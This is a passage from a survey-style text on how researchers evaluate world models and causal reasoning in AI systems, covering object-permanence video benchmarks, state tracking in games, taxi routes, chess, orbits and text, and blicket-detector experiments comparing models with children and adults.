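| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% |
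| People | not reported here | 96.4% |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the scores are the best of several runs. Bordes and colleagues suggest that heavier demands on short-term memory explain the drop, but the scenery and camera movements also changed, so the results don't show whether memory was the cause. V-JEPA did somewhat better on object permanence alone, scoring 63% with fixed cameras and 68% with moving ones.

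A more basic problem is that a model's surprise may depend on something other than whether an event is physically impossible. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) rendered a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. In each setting, the ball either stopped at platform height or kept falling. It should stop at the platform and fall through the opening, so each outcome is normal in one setting and impossible in the other.

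V-JEPA 2 made larger errors on average when the ball stopped, both over an opening and on a platform. An evaluator who had tested only the opening would have concluded that the model understood support. Using a single threshold for calling a clip impossible, Hristov and colleagues classified 81% of the opening clips and 27% of the platform clips correctly, and flagged about 69% of all normal clips as impossible. Repeating a single frame could also raise the error, although nothing in such a clip moves.

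The ball stays visible in this experiment, so the result provides little evidence about object permanence. It does show why an evaluator should test the same motion in one setting where it is possible and another where it is impossible. IntPhys 2 does this with a ball that either changes course or rolls straight on, with and without a brick in its path. A model that always assigns more surprise to a change of course gets one pair right and the other wrong. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) reads a frozen model's prediction about the hidden object at every step, instead of giving each clip one score.

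### Making a model draw what comes next

When a screen hiding a ball comes down, a video generator has to show whether the ball is still there. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, built 150 animated scenarios, 90 about object permanence and 60 about solid objects blocking or striking one another. The model receives a text prompt and the first half of a clip, then generates the second half, which contains the crucial event.

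Two of their examples show different failures. In one, three balls roll into a tunnel, and Gemini Omni Flash generated a fourth, an error about which objects exist. In the other, a ball sits under the front one of three identical cups on a turntable, which then turns 180 degrees. Seedance 2.5 drew the rotation correctly but then lifted the cup now at the front, as if the ball had not moved with its cup.

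Twenty people compared videos from 14 models in blind pairs, and Zhang and colleagues converted their choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Two commercial models that redraw the whole scene tied for first at 1,724. Among the four models that continue a clip from its last frame, the highest score was 1,680, for a model that the researchers had trained on 1.5 million clips from the same scenarios. The next best scored 1,457, so raters should prefer the trained model to it about 78% of the time.

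The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that training produced a general grasp of object permanence. The test used new renderings of scenarios from the training set, and the comparison didn't include the same model before the extra training. Raters also judged natural motion and fidelity to the prompt along with permanence. An Elo rating only ranks models against one another, so the top-rated model could still be wrong most of the time.

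Other benchmarks move the camera instead of the object. For *MemoBench*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 360 clips in which the camera turns away from an ongoing process, such as someone pouring powder, and later turns back. Their Object Reappearance Score adds up an object detector's confidence over the frames in which it finds the object, then divides the total by the number of frames in which the object should be back. If the detector finds a cup in 60 of the 100 frames where it should be back, with an average confidence of 0.8, the score is 0.48. The score measures only whether the object reappears, so a cup in the wrong place or half as full as it should be can score just as well. Separate yes-or-no questions cover the object's state. Chen and colleagues found that none of the ten models they tested reliably kept track of objects that were out of view.

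The easiest way for a model to get around such a test is to keep the camera still. Its video then looks perfectly consistent because the model has no unseen objects to remember. *MBench* (2026) excludes clips in which the required exit and return never happen, and lowers the model's overall score for them.

Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core*, applied a similar filter to 9,600 videos from 23 models, and only 2,073 showed the target leaving view and coming back clearly enough to judge. In one example, a cat is about to jump onto a bed when the camera turns away, so the cat should be on the bed when the camera returns. The generator Hailuo 2.3 had some of the best scores for what was in view, but only 6% of its clips showed a usable return, compared with 73% for Gen3C, which works from a stored 3D record of the scene.

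A system with a stored record can use another shortcut and bring the object back exactly as it was. This passes any test in which nothing changes out of view. To expose it, Lu and colleagues compared events that move an object with events that change it where it stands, such as folding or tipping. Gen3C scored 0.71 on the object's state after its return when the event was a move, and 0.56 when it was a change in place. The researchers conclude that current models tend to resume an event where they left it, and that larger models are no better. In one family, the score fell from 0.66 to 0.62 as the model grew from 1.3 billion to 14 billion parameters.

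These scores are a judging model's average confidence in the right answers, not the share of videos that were correct. They are also weaker evidence of a memory failure than the paper's title suggests. For 14 of the 23 models, the state score was higher after the return than while the target was in view. The two scores cover different sets of clips, but many of these models evidently struggle to depict the event even when it is on camera. Changes in place provide better evidence of a memory problem, because they lowered the score after a return by 0.068 but had a smaller effect on the score in view, which was not statistically significant.

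Newer benchmarks use stricter controls. *WorldMemBench* (2026) instructs its judge not to count a new camera angle or a change of lighting as evidence that a hidden process has advanced. *SceneMemBench* (2026) includes returns to a scene from a new viewpoint, where replaying an old frame won't work, and compares some of the results with real footage the model hasn't seen.

Some of the forgetting may come from the software that runs the model rather than from the model itself. Lin (2026), in *Persistent Computational State*, argues that this software often discards the model's internal state between requests, and that the state can't always be recomputed. A scene that changes when a user comes back to it may therefore reflect lost data. This explanation fits worlds that users build over several requests better than it fits scenes that change after the view turns away within a single clip.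 An evaluator can check it by running the same scene twice, once with the state saved between requests and once without.

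## Testing state tracking in games, routes and text

With video, somebody has to judge what a generated picture shows. Board games, street maps and some puzzles avoid this problem because their rules determine the state exactly. An evaluator can compute the right answer after any sequence of moves and compare it with the model's output.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes such environments as deterministic finite automata, which have a finite number of states, a finite set of moves, and a rule that gives the next state for each move or marks the move as illegal. The model learns to predict the next move from lists of moves alone, so the whole state, such as the position on a board, is hidden from it. "World model" here covers both states and transitions, and a model has recovered it if it allows exactly the sequences that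 the rules allow.

### Why legal moves are a poor score

The obvious way to score a model is by the share of its preferred next moves that are legal. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has recovered the whole automaton if it identifies exactly which moves are legal after every possible history, but a model can get an almost perfect score while having recovered almost none of the automaton.

Their example is a variant of Connect-4 in which two players drop disks into seven columns until the grid is full, and nobody wins. The state is the number of disks in each column. Suppose the grid has 1,000 rows and a model picks columns at random, ignoring all previous moves. Its move can be illegal only if some column is full. Each column holds between 0 and 1,000 disks, so no column is full in (1,000/1,001)⁷, or 99.3%, of states. The model therefore makes a legal move in over 99% of states without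 tracking the board.

The score fails because different boards often allow the same next move. For example, two boards might differ only in column 1, which has room for three more disks on board A and two on board B. If the other columns are nearly empty, the next disk can go in any column on either board, and the difference appears only when someone tries to drop a third disk into column 1. A test that checks only the next move can't show whether the model distinguishes the two boards.

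### Compression and distinction

Vafa and colleagues propose two measures that cover longer continuations. Both depend on which continuations the model "allows", meaning it gives every move in them a probability above a threshold, normally 1%.

*Compression* tests whether the model treats two histories alike when they lead to the same state. The evaluator picks a state and two histories that reach it, samples continuations that the model allows after one history, and checks whether the model also allows them after the other. A single mismatch gives a score of zero for that pair. In the Connect-4 variant, the histories "1, 2" and "2, 1" both leave one disk in each of the first two columns. If the model allows "3, 3" after "1, 2" but not after "2, 1", it fails for this pair.

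*Distinction* tests whether the model treats histories differently when they lead to different states. The evaluator picks two states and finds the shortest continuations that are legal from one but not from the other. For example, "1, 1, 1" is legal on board A but not on board B. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model allows on A and rejects on B. Precision is the share of the continuations the model allows only on A that are in fact legal only on A. A model that allows "1, 1, 1" on both boards lowers its recall. One that allows "2" on A but rejects it on B lowers its precision, because that move is legal on both.

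The random picker treats all histories alike, so it gets a perfect compression score but a distinction recall of zero. An evaluator therefore needs both measures.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on taxi journeys in Manhattan and then applied the measures to them. The map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes computed with street lengths altered to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks.

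All three almost always chose a legal next turn. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of the new journeys it was given. The researchers then introduced detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with a random legal one, always leaving a way to reach the destination. These are the results in percent:

| | Shortest routes | Routes with traffic | Random walks |
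|---|---|---|---|
| Legal next turns | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Compression | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Distinction, precision | 35 | 37 | 99 |
| Distinction, recall | 20 | 24 | 100 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 99 | 96 | 99 |
| Valid routes, 1% chance of a detour per turn | 69 | 52 | 99 |
| Valid routes, 10% chance | 8 | 3 | 100 |
| Valid routes, 75% chance | 0 | 0 | 74 |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 38 turns. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, a route of that length has a 68% chance of meeting none. The model completed 69% of its routes, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make it fail.

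The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by each model's directions. They kept the real intersections and added a false street only when no real one would fit. Even for the random-walk model, the map had streets running in impossible directions and others that would have to pass over the streets between them. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, the researchers corrupted correct routes at the model's own error rate and drew a map from those. That map was much closer to the real one.

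The random-walk model handled detours well even though its map was impossible and its compression score was only 50%. Evidence from three models is only suggestive, but telling different places apart seems to have mattered more for rerouting than recognising the same place when it was reached by different routes.

### Othello and seating puzzles

The type of training data mattered just as much in Othello. Vafa and colleagues tested two existing models, one trained on championship games and one on synthetic games. The two perform similarly on older tests, including one in which a classifier predicts the board state from the network's activity. But the championship model scored 0% on compression and 27% on distinction recall, while the synthetic-game model scored 98% and 100%. When the researchers replaced 10% of each model's moves with random legal ones, the championship model completed 5%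 of games legally and the synthetic-game model completed 97%.

They also gave language models puzzles about three people in three seats, where the state is the set of seating arrangements that the clues still permit. GPT-4 solved every puzzle with enough clues to fix the arrangement, but scored only 21% on compression and 56% on distinction recall. The best compression score among eight models, all from 2024 or earlier, was 53%. This version of the compression test is strict. The model judges up to five further clues after each of two sets of clues that permit the same arrangements, and fails if any pair of verdicts differs. A model whose verdicts differed on 27% of clues, independently, would also score 21%. GPT-4 was therefore inconsistent, but it may still have had some grasp of the puzzle.

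### Searching for an illegal move

The threshold is a weak point of both measures. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, call it ad hoc. They also point out that training on expert games gives a model no basis for distinguishing illegal moves from bad ones, since experts play neither. Such a model may give a legal blunder a probability well below 1%, which the measures count as rejecting a legal move. Vafa and colleagues tried other thresholds and rules, but any such rule is still the evaluator's choice.

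Balogh and Jelasity drop the threshold and look only at the move the model plays. They call a model *sound* if this move is legal after every legal history, so one counterexample proves it unsound. To find one in chess, they let an attacker play White against the model. Each turn, the attacker picks the legal move after which the model gives the highest probability to some illegal reply.

The researchers trained 24 small transformers on six collections of games, and none was sound. The models trained on the largest collections made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time on ordinary test games. But one of them, trained on ten million random games, eventually made an illegal move in 97% of its games against the attacker, 67% of games against random legal moves, and 17% of games in which White played the model's own preferred legal moves.

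A model trained on 16 million human games looked much safer, with the attacker succeeding just under 40% of the time. When games began with 60 random moves, the attacker succeeded 86% of the time, apparently because the model had been relying on familiar positions. Many models also became unreliable soon after a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data, although the rules of chess are the same in longer games.

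The attacker must be strong, because a model that survives a weak attack may fail a stronger one. Balogh and Jelasity also tried the adversarial detours of Vafa and colleagues, which pick the legal move the model considers least likely, but these attacks worked only about as well as random moves. Even with a strong attacker, failing to find an error doesn't prove soundness. Soundness is also a lower standard than recovering the rules, since a model needs to produce only one legal move each time, not know all of them.

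### From orbits to forces

A model that predicts well might also fail when it has to apply what it knows to a new task. To test this, Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer on ten million sequences of planetary positions in simulated solar systems (*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, 2025). The model predicted new positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit).

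In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and velocities of the planets and their sun determine where the planets go next. The masses and positions also determine the gravitational force between a planet and its sun, which is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. A model that already tracks these quantities should need few examples to learn to predict the force. The researchers trained the model further on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly.

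They then trained it on forces from thousands of solar systems and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. Each of five samples gave a different formula, and none was Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. A simpler learner that received the true state recovered the correct law from every sample, so the task was feasible.

The general method, which resembles compression and distinction, repeatedly trains a model on small invented tasks whose answers depend only on the state. The evaluator then checks whether the model's predictions agree for histories that reach the same state and differ for histories that don't. In Othello, a transformer trained on millions of games scored 0.70 for agreement and 0.62 for difference, where 1 is perfect. The same network without that training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves hadn't made the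 model more likely to rely on the board when learning new tasks. Sequence models trained to output the board itself often produced boards that contained errors but still allowed the correct set of legal moves, so they had recovered just enough of the state to do well on the usual score.

Failing to learn a new task quickly doesn't prove that a network lacks the information. The failure may also be specific to one design. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the original model received positions. It used 7,000 unrelated symbols per coordinate, which made it hard to learn which positions are close together. They instead gave transformers numerical coordinates and added noise during training to keep errors from building up.

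What these transformers learned depended on how many past positions they received. With 100 positions, the network's activity encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of 0.998) and the forces less well (about 0.9). With only two, it encoded the forces almost perfectly (0.999). The network with 100 positions made better predictions, even though it was fitting a curve, like the orrery in Mitchell's scale of models, rather than computing forces. Liu and colleagues used simplified orbits and read the forces off the network's activity. They didn't repeat the test of learning a new task, so their result shows that a transformer can represent forces but not that it would apply them.

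### Following objects through a text

Evaluators need tests that language models can take without special training. In *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, Kim and Schuster (2023) described the contents of seven boxes, listed up to 12 changes such as "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1", and asked what a box contained. They found that, of the models they tested without further training, only the GPT-3.5 models, which had been trained on a lot of code, could track the objects. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) separates out the boxes that no change affects, because a model can get those right by copying the first description.

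A model can use a shortcut to answer correctly about a box whose contents have changed. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, found that the models they studied don't update the boxes as they read. The models gather the relevant facts only when they reach the question, and they treat a removed object as gone from every box. This works in the original task because each object appears only once. To test for the shortcut, Tang and colleagues put a pill in each of two boxes, removed one and asked about the other box. CodeLlama-13B wrongly left out the remaining pill in 56% of cases, and the larger Llama 3.1 70B did so in 27%. When the researchers removed an object and then put it into the box they asked about, CodeLlama left it out in 62% of cases and Llama in 1%.

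The style of the text makes a large difference. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) replaced the numbered boxes with short stories about someone tidying a room, and tested 48 people on the same material. People chose the right answer from two options 79% of the time. A model with 410 million parameters matched them, and two models with about 70 billion parameters were nearly perfect.

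However, these stories may require little tracking. In all of the published examples, an object ends up in the last place the story names for it, so a system could look up that place and ignore the rest of the story.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces StateBench, which separates problems that allow such a lookup from those that don't. It has four levels, written here as changes to variables in a program:

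| Change | Example | What the answer requires |
|---|---|---|
| Set once | x = 4 | Finding the line that sets x |
| Overwrite | x = 4, later x = 2 | Finding the last line that sets x |
| Update | x = x + 3 | Combining the changes since x was last set |
| Swap | x and y trade values | Following a value from one variable to another |

Each problem comes in all four versions, with the same number of variables and changes at the same points, so length alone can't explain a difference between levels. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna all did well on setting and overwriting. They fell to chance on updates and swaps once the text reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Evaluators should record whether a model is allowed to run code during the test, because a short script would solve every level.

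The benchmark's theoretical results suggest one reason why swaps are hard. If a standard conjecture about computational complexity holds, no single idealised transformer can track arbitrary swaps over texts of every length in one pass. Writing out intermediate steps can ease this kind of limit. Wording also affects performance, as smaller models could be almost perfect on a problem in one format and close to chance on the same problem written as changes to spreadsheet cells.

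A drop in accuracy over a long text can have several causes. In *WMIP* (2026), which tests running totals, accuracy across a group of models fell from 44.4% after three updates to 0.8% after 100. The same models got 85% of single sums right, so arithmetic errors explain only part of the failure. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models in the group, ran out of space on every question in this part of the test, so its low scores don't measure tracking. Longer histories can also produce more complicated states. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) controls for this by skipping the early steps and starting the model from the state they would have produced. State complexity alone didn't account for the decline.

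### Tracking without finding a cause

A system could get full marks on nearly all of these tests without having to discover what causes what. The text states each change, and the change always happens. A chess move has the same effect no matter who makes it or why, so there is no confounder.

Suppose a language model reads a log of the lever and the lamp from the earlier example, with 1,000 entries such as "lever pressed, lamp on". It can correctly report whether the lamp is on at any point in the log and still mistakenly treat the lever as the cause of the light. Longer logs, or lamps that swap places, would make the tracking harder without testing whether the model makes this mistake.

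The taxi detours come closer to an intervention, because the evaluator overrides the model's choice. But they change only which legal turn the taxi takes, and so test the effects of actions the model could have chosen itself. In the orbit study, the model has to calculate forces, which are part of the mechanism, but only for planets moving as usual. It doesn't have to predict where the planets would go if the sun were heavier.

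## Testing whether an agent finds out which action causes which outcome

Evaluators test whether a system can discover a cause by giving it an unfamiliar machine and letting it experiment. The machine is usually Gopnik and Sobel's blicket detector, which lights up in response to certain objects, called blickets, that look no different from the others. The detector needs either just one blicket (a *disjunctive* rule) or at least two (a *conjunctive* rule). The system tries objects on the detector, alone or together, and then has to name the blickets and the rule.

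Every object stays in view, so a system is unlikely to fail because it lost track of one. It must remember earlier results, unless the evaluator shows it a log of them.

### Eleven possible machines

Suppose there are three objects, A, B and C. If the rule is disjunctive, the blickets could be any one, two or three of them, which makes seven hypotheses. If it is conjunctive, at least two objects must be blickets, which makes four more. An agent might narrow down the 11 hypotheses like this, where "BC" means that B and C are the blickets:

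| Test | Result | Disjunctive hypotheses left | Conjunctive hypotheses left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | Dark | B; C; BC | AB; AC; BC; ABC | 7 |
| A and B | Lit | B; BC | AB; ABC | 4 |
| B alone | Dark | None | AB; ABC | 2 |
| A and C | Lit | None | ABC | 1 |

The first test rules out every disjunctive hypothesis in which A is a blicket, but none of the conjunctive ones, because a single object never lights a conjunctive machine. If only A and B were blickets, the machine would have stayed dark in the last test. It lit, so all three objects are blickets and the machine needs two of them to light.

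Suppose another agent gets the same machine and never tests an object alone. It tries A and B, then A and C, then B and C, then all three, and the machine lights every time. The number of remaining hypotheses falls to 8, then 6, then 5, and stays at 5 after the last test. Four of those five are disjunctive, so the agent will probably say that any one blicket is enough. That answer is wrong but reasonable given the results, because the agent's mistake was in choosing the tests.

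Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) turn such counts into a score in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*. The information gain of a test is log₂(hypotheses before / hypotheses after), measured in bits. The agent that tested objects alone gained log₂(11), or about 3.46 bits, the maximum possible. The other agent ran the same number of tests and gained log₂(11/5), or about 1.14 bits.

Researchers define "conjunctive" differently. In some versions, including the one Samiei and colleagues used, the machine lights only when *all* the blickets are on it. Under that rule, the first three results in the table would already show which objects are blickets, because A and B couldn't light a machine that also needed C. Test counts from the two versions therefore aren't comparable.

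### What children and early learning systems did

In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models*, Kosoy, Liu and colleagues (2022) let 85 children aged four and five play freely with a virtual detector and three objects. Beforehand, the children watched a video of two other detectors. The video showed some children that one detector was disjunctive and the other conjunctive, but left the rules open for the rest.

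On average, the children lit the detector in less than 30 seconds and kept going for about three minutes in all. Those who had seen both rules tried about 5.4 of the seven possible combinations, and the others tried about 3.8. The children often repeated a combination or put the same objects on in a different order. This wastes tests if there are only 11 hypotheses, but it makes sense for a child who thinks the order might matter. In every condition, the children were more likely to call an object a blicket if it was one, though they made many mistakes. The researchers didn't ask them to state the rule, so the experiment doesn't show how often they worked it out.

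Kosoy, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses*, gave a similar detector to learning systems. Reinforcement learning agents, trained for up to three million steps, learned to name the blickets when training covered every hypothesis, but did badly on hypotheses left out of training. The agents may have trained on too few hypotheses to learn anything general.

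The researchers also trained a network to imitate recorded play, and it struggled mostly because it explored too little. On the final quiz, it scored 0.16 out of 3 after training on random play, and 2.37 when the researchers forced 15 steps of exploration before the quiz. The language models GPT-3 and PaLM did not need to explore, because they received a full set of test results. They usually picked the right rule if the introduction had shown both rules, but GPT-3 wrongly named as many as seven other objects as blickets, including some from other machines.

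### Expecting one cause to be enough

Adults do worse than young children at discovering conjunctive rules from evidence someone else presents. They tend to assume that one blicket is enough to activate the detector. GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) found the same tendency in language models in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*. They turned the detector into a text game in which a model types commands to put objects on it or take them off, then answers questions.

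The models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, were reliable on disjunctive machines but often failed on conjunctive ones, even when the evidence for the conjunctive rule was just as strong. The gap appeared across model families, sizes and prompting methods, and performance got worse with more objects. GX-Chen and colleagues also compared the models' inferences with human data and found that they resembled those of adults, not children. The researchers suggest that models may have learned this bias toward disjunctive rules from their training text.

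The researchers could also largely remove the model's bias toward disjunctive rules. They asked it for many hypotheses, removed duplicates, treated the rest as equally likely, and told it to choose tests that would eliminate as many as possible. With enough hypotheses at the start, the model did as well on conjunctive machines as on disjunctive ones. So the model could use the evidence, but it had started with skewed assumptions about which rules were likely.

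Models don't share every causal bias that adults have. When two possible causes share one effect and the effect has happened, learning that one cause is present makes the other less likely. People tend to adjust too little for this. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) tested more than 20 models and found that most of them don't share this bias.

Samiei and colleagues ran a newer comparison with four objects, two of them blickets. Here are the percentages of trials in which adults and models, choosing their own tests, got both the blickets and the rule right:

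| | Disjunctive | Conjunctive |
|---|---|---|
| Adults, average | 94 | 67 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 92 |
| GPT-5 mini | 96 | 63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79 | 42 |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 100 | 33 |
| o4-mini | 75 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 46 | 4 |

Every model did worse on the conjunctive machine, but GPT-5 beat the average adult on both machines. The researchers emphasise that even strong models generally fell short of the top humans. However, they chose those humans for getting everything right, so no model could have beaten them on accuracy. The models' percentages are also rough because each comes from only six arrangements of blickets, repeated four times.

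### Scoring exploration apart from inference

An agent might give a wrong answer about the detector because its tests were uninformative or because it drew a bad conclusion from them. The evaluator can score the tests from the agent's log alone, by counting the hypotheses still consistent with the results. To score the conclusions, the evaluator gives several systems the same log and asks each one to identify the blickets and the rule.

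If the agent that never tested an object alone answers correctly after reading the other agent's four results, its inference is fine and it needs to learn to choose better tests. If it still says that any one blicket is enough, it is ignoring evidence that rules this out. GX-Chen and colleagues made this kind of comparison with logs from an ideal explorer, a random one and other models. They found the disjunctive bias both in the tests that models chose and in the conclusions they drew from a given log.

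Samiei and colleagues paired each adult who ran tests with another who only watched those tests and their results. On conjunctive machines, 69% of the adults who chose the tests identified exactly the right blickets, compared with 45% of those who watched. Both groups had the same evidence, so the difference must come from people using evidence differently when they choose the tests themselves. If the same is true of an AI system, its score when given a log of another agent's tests will understate how well it reasons from its own.

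A third group proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's tests, and only 12% of them identified the right blickets. Samiei and colleagues conclude that planning a test helps only if the learner sees its result. But these participants may also have matched results to the wrong tests, which would have made their evidence misleading as well as less useful.

### When the rule changes

Simple detector tasks no longer separate strong models. In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a detector with five objects and up to 75 actions, and it solved the ordinary disjunctive and conjunctive versions every time. They therefore made harder versions. In the main one, objects A and B together light the detector, but the rule changes without warning after a set number of successes. In the most demanding variant, the detector then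 needs C, D and E to light.

The researchers tested the model alone and with two kinds of scaffolding, meaning software that structures the model's work. One was a written plan with four stages: test single objects, test combinations, review the evidence, and verify. The other was a set of monitors, run by a smaller model, that looked for signs of trouble and sent the agent a notice. These are the results of 50 runs for each version:

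| | Model alone | With plan | With plan and monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered before the change (right) | 13 | 3 | 4 |
| Answered just after the change, before seeing its effect (wrong) | 7 | 14 | 3 |
| Saw the effect and answered correctly | 22 | 31 | 41 |
| Saw the effect and answered wrongly | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Total right | 35 | 34 | 45 |

The plan did not change the total score, but 13 of the correct answers from the model alone came from runs in which it stopped before the rule changed. Among runs in which the agent saw the new rule at work, accuracy rose from 73% for the model alone to 94% with the plan. Adding the monitors barely changed this accuracy but cut the share of premature answers from 28% to 6%. The researchers separated the runs this way only after an earlier round had revealed the premature answers. The accuracy percentages also compare different sets of runs, because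 some versions of the agent reached the new rule more often than others.

The bare model named all five objects in all eight of the wrong answers it gave after seeing the change. It had noticed that the old rule no longer worked but hadn't found out which objects mattered. The scaffolded results are weaker evidence of discovery, because one of the monitors alerted the agent that the rule appeared to have changed. The researchers had anticipated that possibility and written it into the software.

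The scaffolding gave no reliable benefit when the right objects lit the machine only 70% of the time, or when they had to go on the machine in a particular order. In the 70% test, all three versions got between 73% and 77% right. In a four-object test of order, the bare model got 20% right and the fully scaffolded one got 30%.

The agent also has to track the rule as part of the hidden state, because the rule changes with a count of past successes that the agent isn't told about. An agent that fails may have either drawn the wrong conclusion from its tests or failed to update a correct one when the rule changed.

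### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

A language model learns mostly from text that others wrote, and Pearl has argued that a system trained on data alone is limited to association. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) showed that such a system can still learn *how to find out* what causes what, if it can intervene during the test.

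In one experiment, a network learned to copy an expert from generated records, without ever acting itself. Each record shows the expert working with five variables, A to E, with different causal links in each record. The expert first sets each variable in turn and watches what happens to the others. It then gets a target, such as making E as high as possible, and sets whichever variable will best achieve it.

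In the training records, D never influenced E. In the test, D was the strongest influence on E, and the network could now act. It ran the experiments, discovered the link and earned close to the highest possible reward. Simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value or relying on correlations, could have earned some of that reward, but the network's choices matched the expert's more closely than those of any of these rules.

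This seems to conflict with Ortega and colleagues' puzzle, in which a model that copies an expert wrongly treats its own choice of box as evidence of where the prize is. But their expert knows where the prize is before it chooses, and the record doesn't show how it knows. The expert in the later experiment starts with no such knowledge and learns everything from tests that are in the record, so a learner can copy the whole procedure.

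Much ordinary text is like those records. A scientific article or an account of fixing a computer program describes what somebody changed, what happened and why. Lampinen and colleagues point out that an experiment is still an experiment, rather than just an observation, when someone other than the reader did it.

"Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models" tested whether Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text, could find out by experiment whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. In each round, the model could change one feature of an object, pick an object up and see if the reward came. The prompt contained four worked examples covering two of the three features. The model then succeeded in rounds where the third feature mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

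The test favoured Chinchilla because it chose from a list of actions and the researchers picked the prompts that worked best on the two familiar features. All these experiments also used small systems of causes. The results show that training on text alone doesn't rule out the ability to experiment, but they don't show how often such training produces it. To find out whether a particular system has this ability, an evaluator has to give it a new machine and let it act.

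### Keeping remembered causes out of the test

A model can correctly say that touching a hot stove burns your hand because it has read this many times. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) distinguishes such knowledge from pure causal reasoning, which uses formal rules to work out what causes what. Evaluators can't tell the two apart with a test about familiar causes. The blicket detector avoids this problem because the evaluator picks new blickets for every trial, so the model can't have read the answer.

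The game may already be familiar to the model, though. *REASONING GYM* (2025), a public collection of exercises for training language models, includes blicket puzzles in which the model is given some test results and must predict whether another combination will light the detector. A model trained on these may have learned a routine that works only for this game. Samiei and colleagues called their objects "nexioms" so that neither people nor models would recognise the task by name, but renaming gives limited protection because the model still faces four objects and the same two rules. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) goes further by enlarging the set of possible rules and objects. It also has separate turns for testing and guessing, so an evaluator can see when a model commits to an explanation.

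Familiarity can greatly affect scores on written benchmarks of causal reasoning. CLadder, released in 2023, consists of yes-or-no questions, each at one of Pearl's three levels, with a system of causes described in words and some probabilities. GPT-4 originally scored 62.0%, according to *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), and recent reasoning models regularly score above 90%. But Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, got 87% from a simple classifier that used only superficial features of the questions. Many questions about the effect of an action could be answered by comparing the first two probabilities in the text. On the machine with the hidden timer, that comparison would wrongly suggest that the lever works.

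Clarke and colleagues also deleted the description of what causes what, which should have made the questions unanswerable, but the accuracy of five leading models fell by at most 4.2 percentage points. They think the models have probably learned CLadder's patterns from copies online. On CounterBench, a similar benchmark, leading models scored about 50%, no better than guessing. But the simple classifier scored 79% there, so the answers can be partly predicted from CounterBench's wording too, and it is odd that the models didn't benefit from this.

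An older benchmark, Corr2Cause, tests whether a model can tell if a causal claim follows from a list of correlations. None of the 17 models in its original test did well. Extra training raised scores, but *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025) notes that models trained this way fail when only the variable names change. A high score on either benchmark is no longer good evidence that a model understands causes.

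Tests with an unfamiliar detector still don't measure whether an agent can distinguish watching something happen from making it happen, which is part of causal understanding. The agent places every object itself, so there is no confounder. *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) deliberately includes confounders and other traps. An agent designs drones by deciding how strongly to protect each of seven parts. It can send out 200 drones in up to ten batches to learn what helps them survive, and its final design then flies in a fleet of 1,000.

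In one scenario, hidden electromagnetic interference affects both how high drones fly and how often they fail, so altitude predicts survival without causing it. In another, a working antenna gives off signals that help the enemy find the drone. The agent sees damage only on drones that return, and most of these have broken antennas. Strengthening the antenna therefore seems sensible, but it makes drones easier for the enemy to find.

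Claude Opus 4.5, the best of 30 models, reached a survival rate of 68%, while the best possible designs reach 78% to 85%, depending on the scenario. Stronger models released since then may do better. On *CausalDS* (2026), which tests causal reasoning in data analysis, GPT-5.5 had a pass rate of 81.0% and GPT-6 had a pass rate of 96.1%.

Chen and colleagues also graded the agents' written explanations, and only 5% to 7% of sessions earned any credit for causal reasoning. Many successful designs seem to have come from trial and error. Some agents may have understood more than they wrote down, but a good survival rate on its own is weak evidence of understanding.

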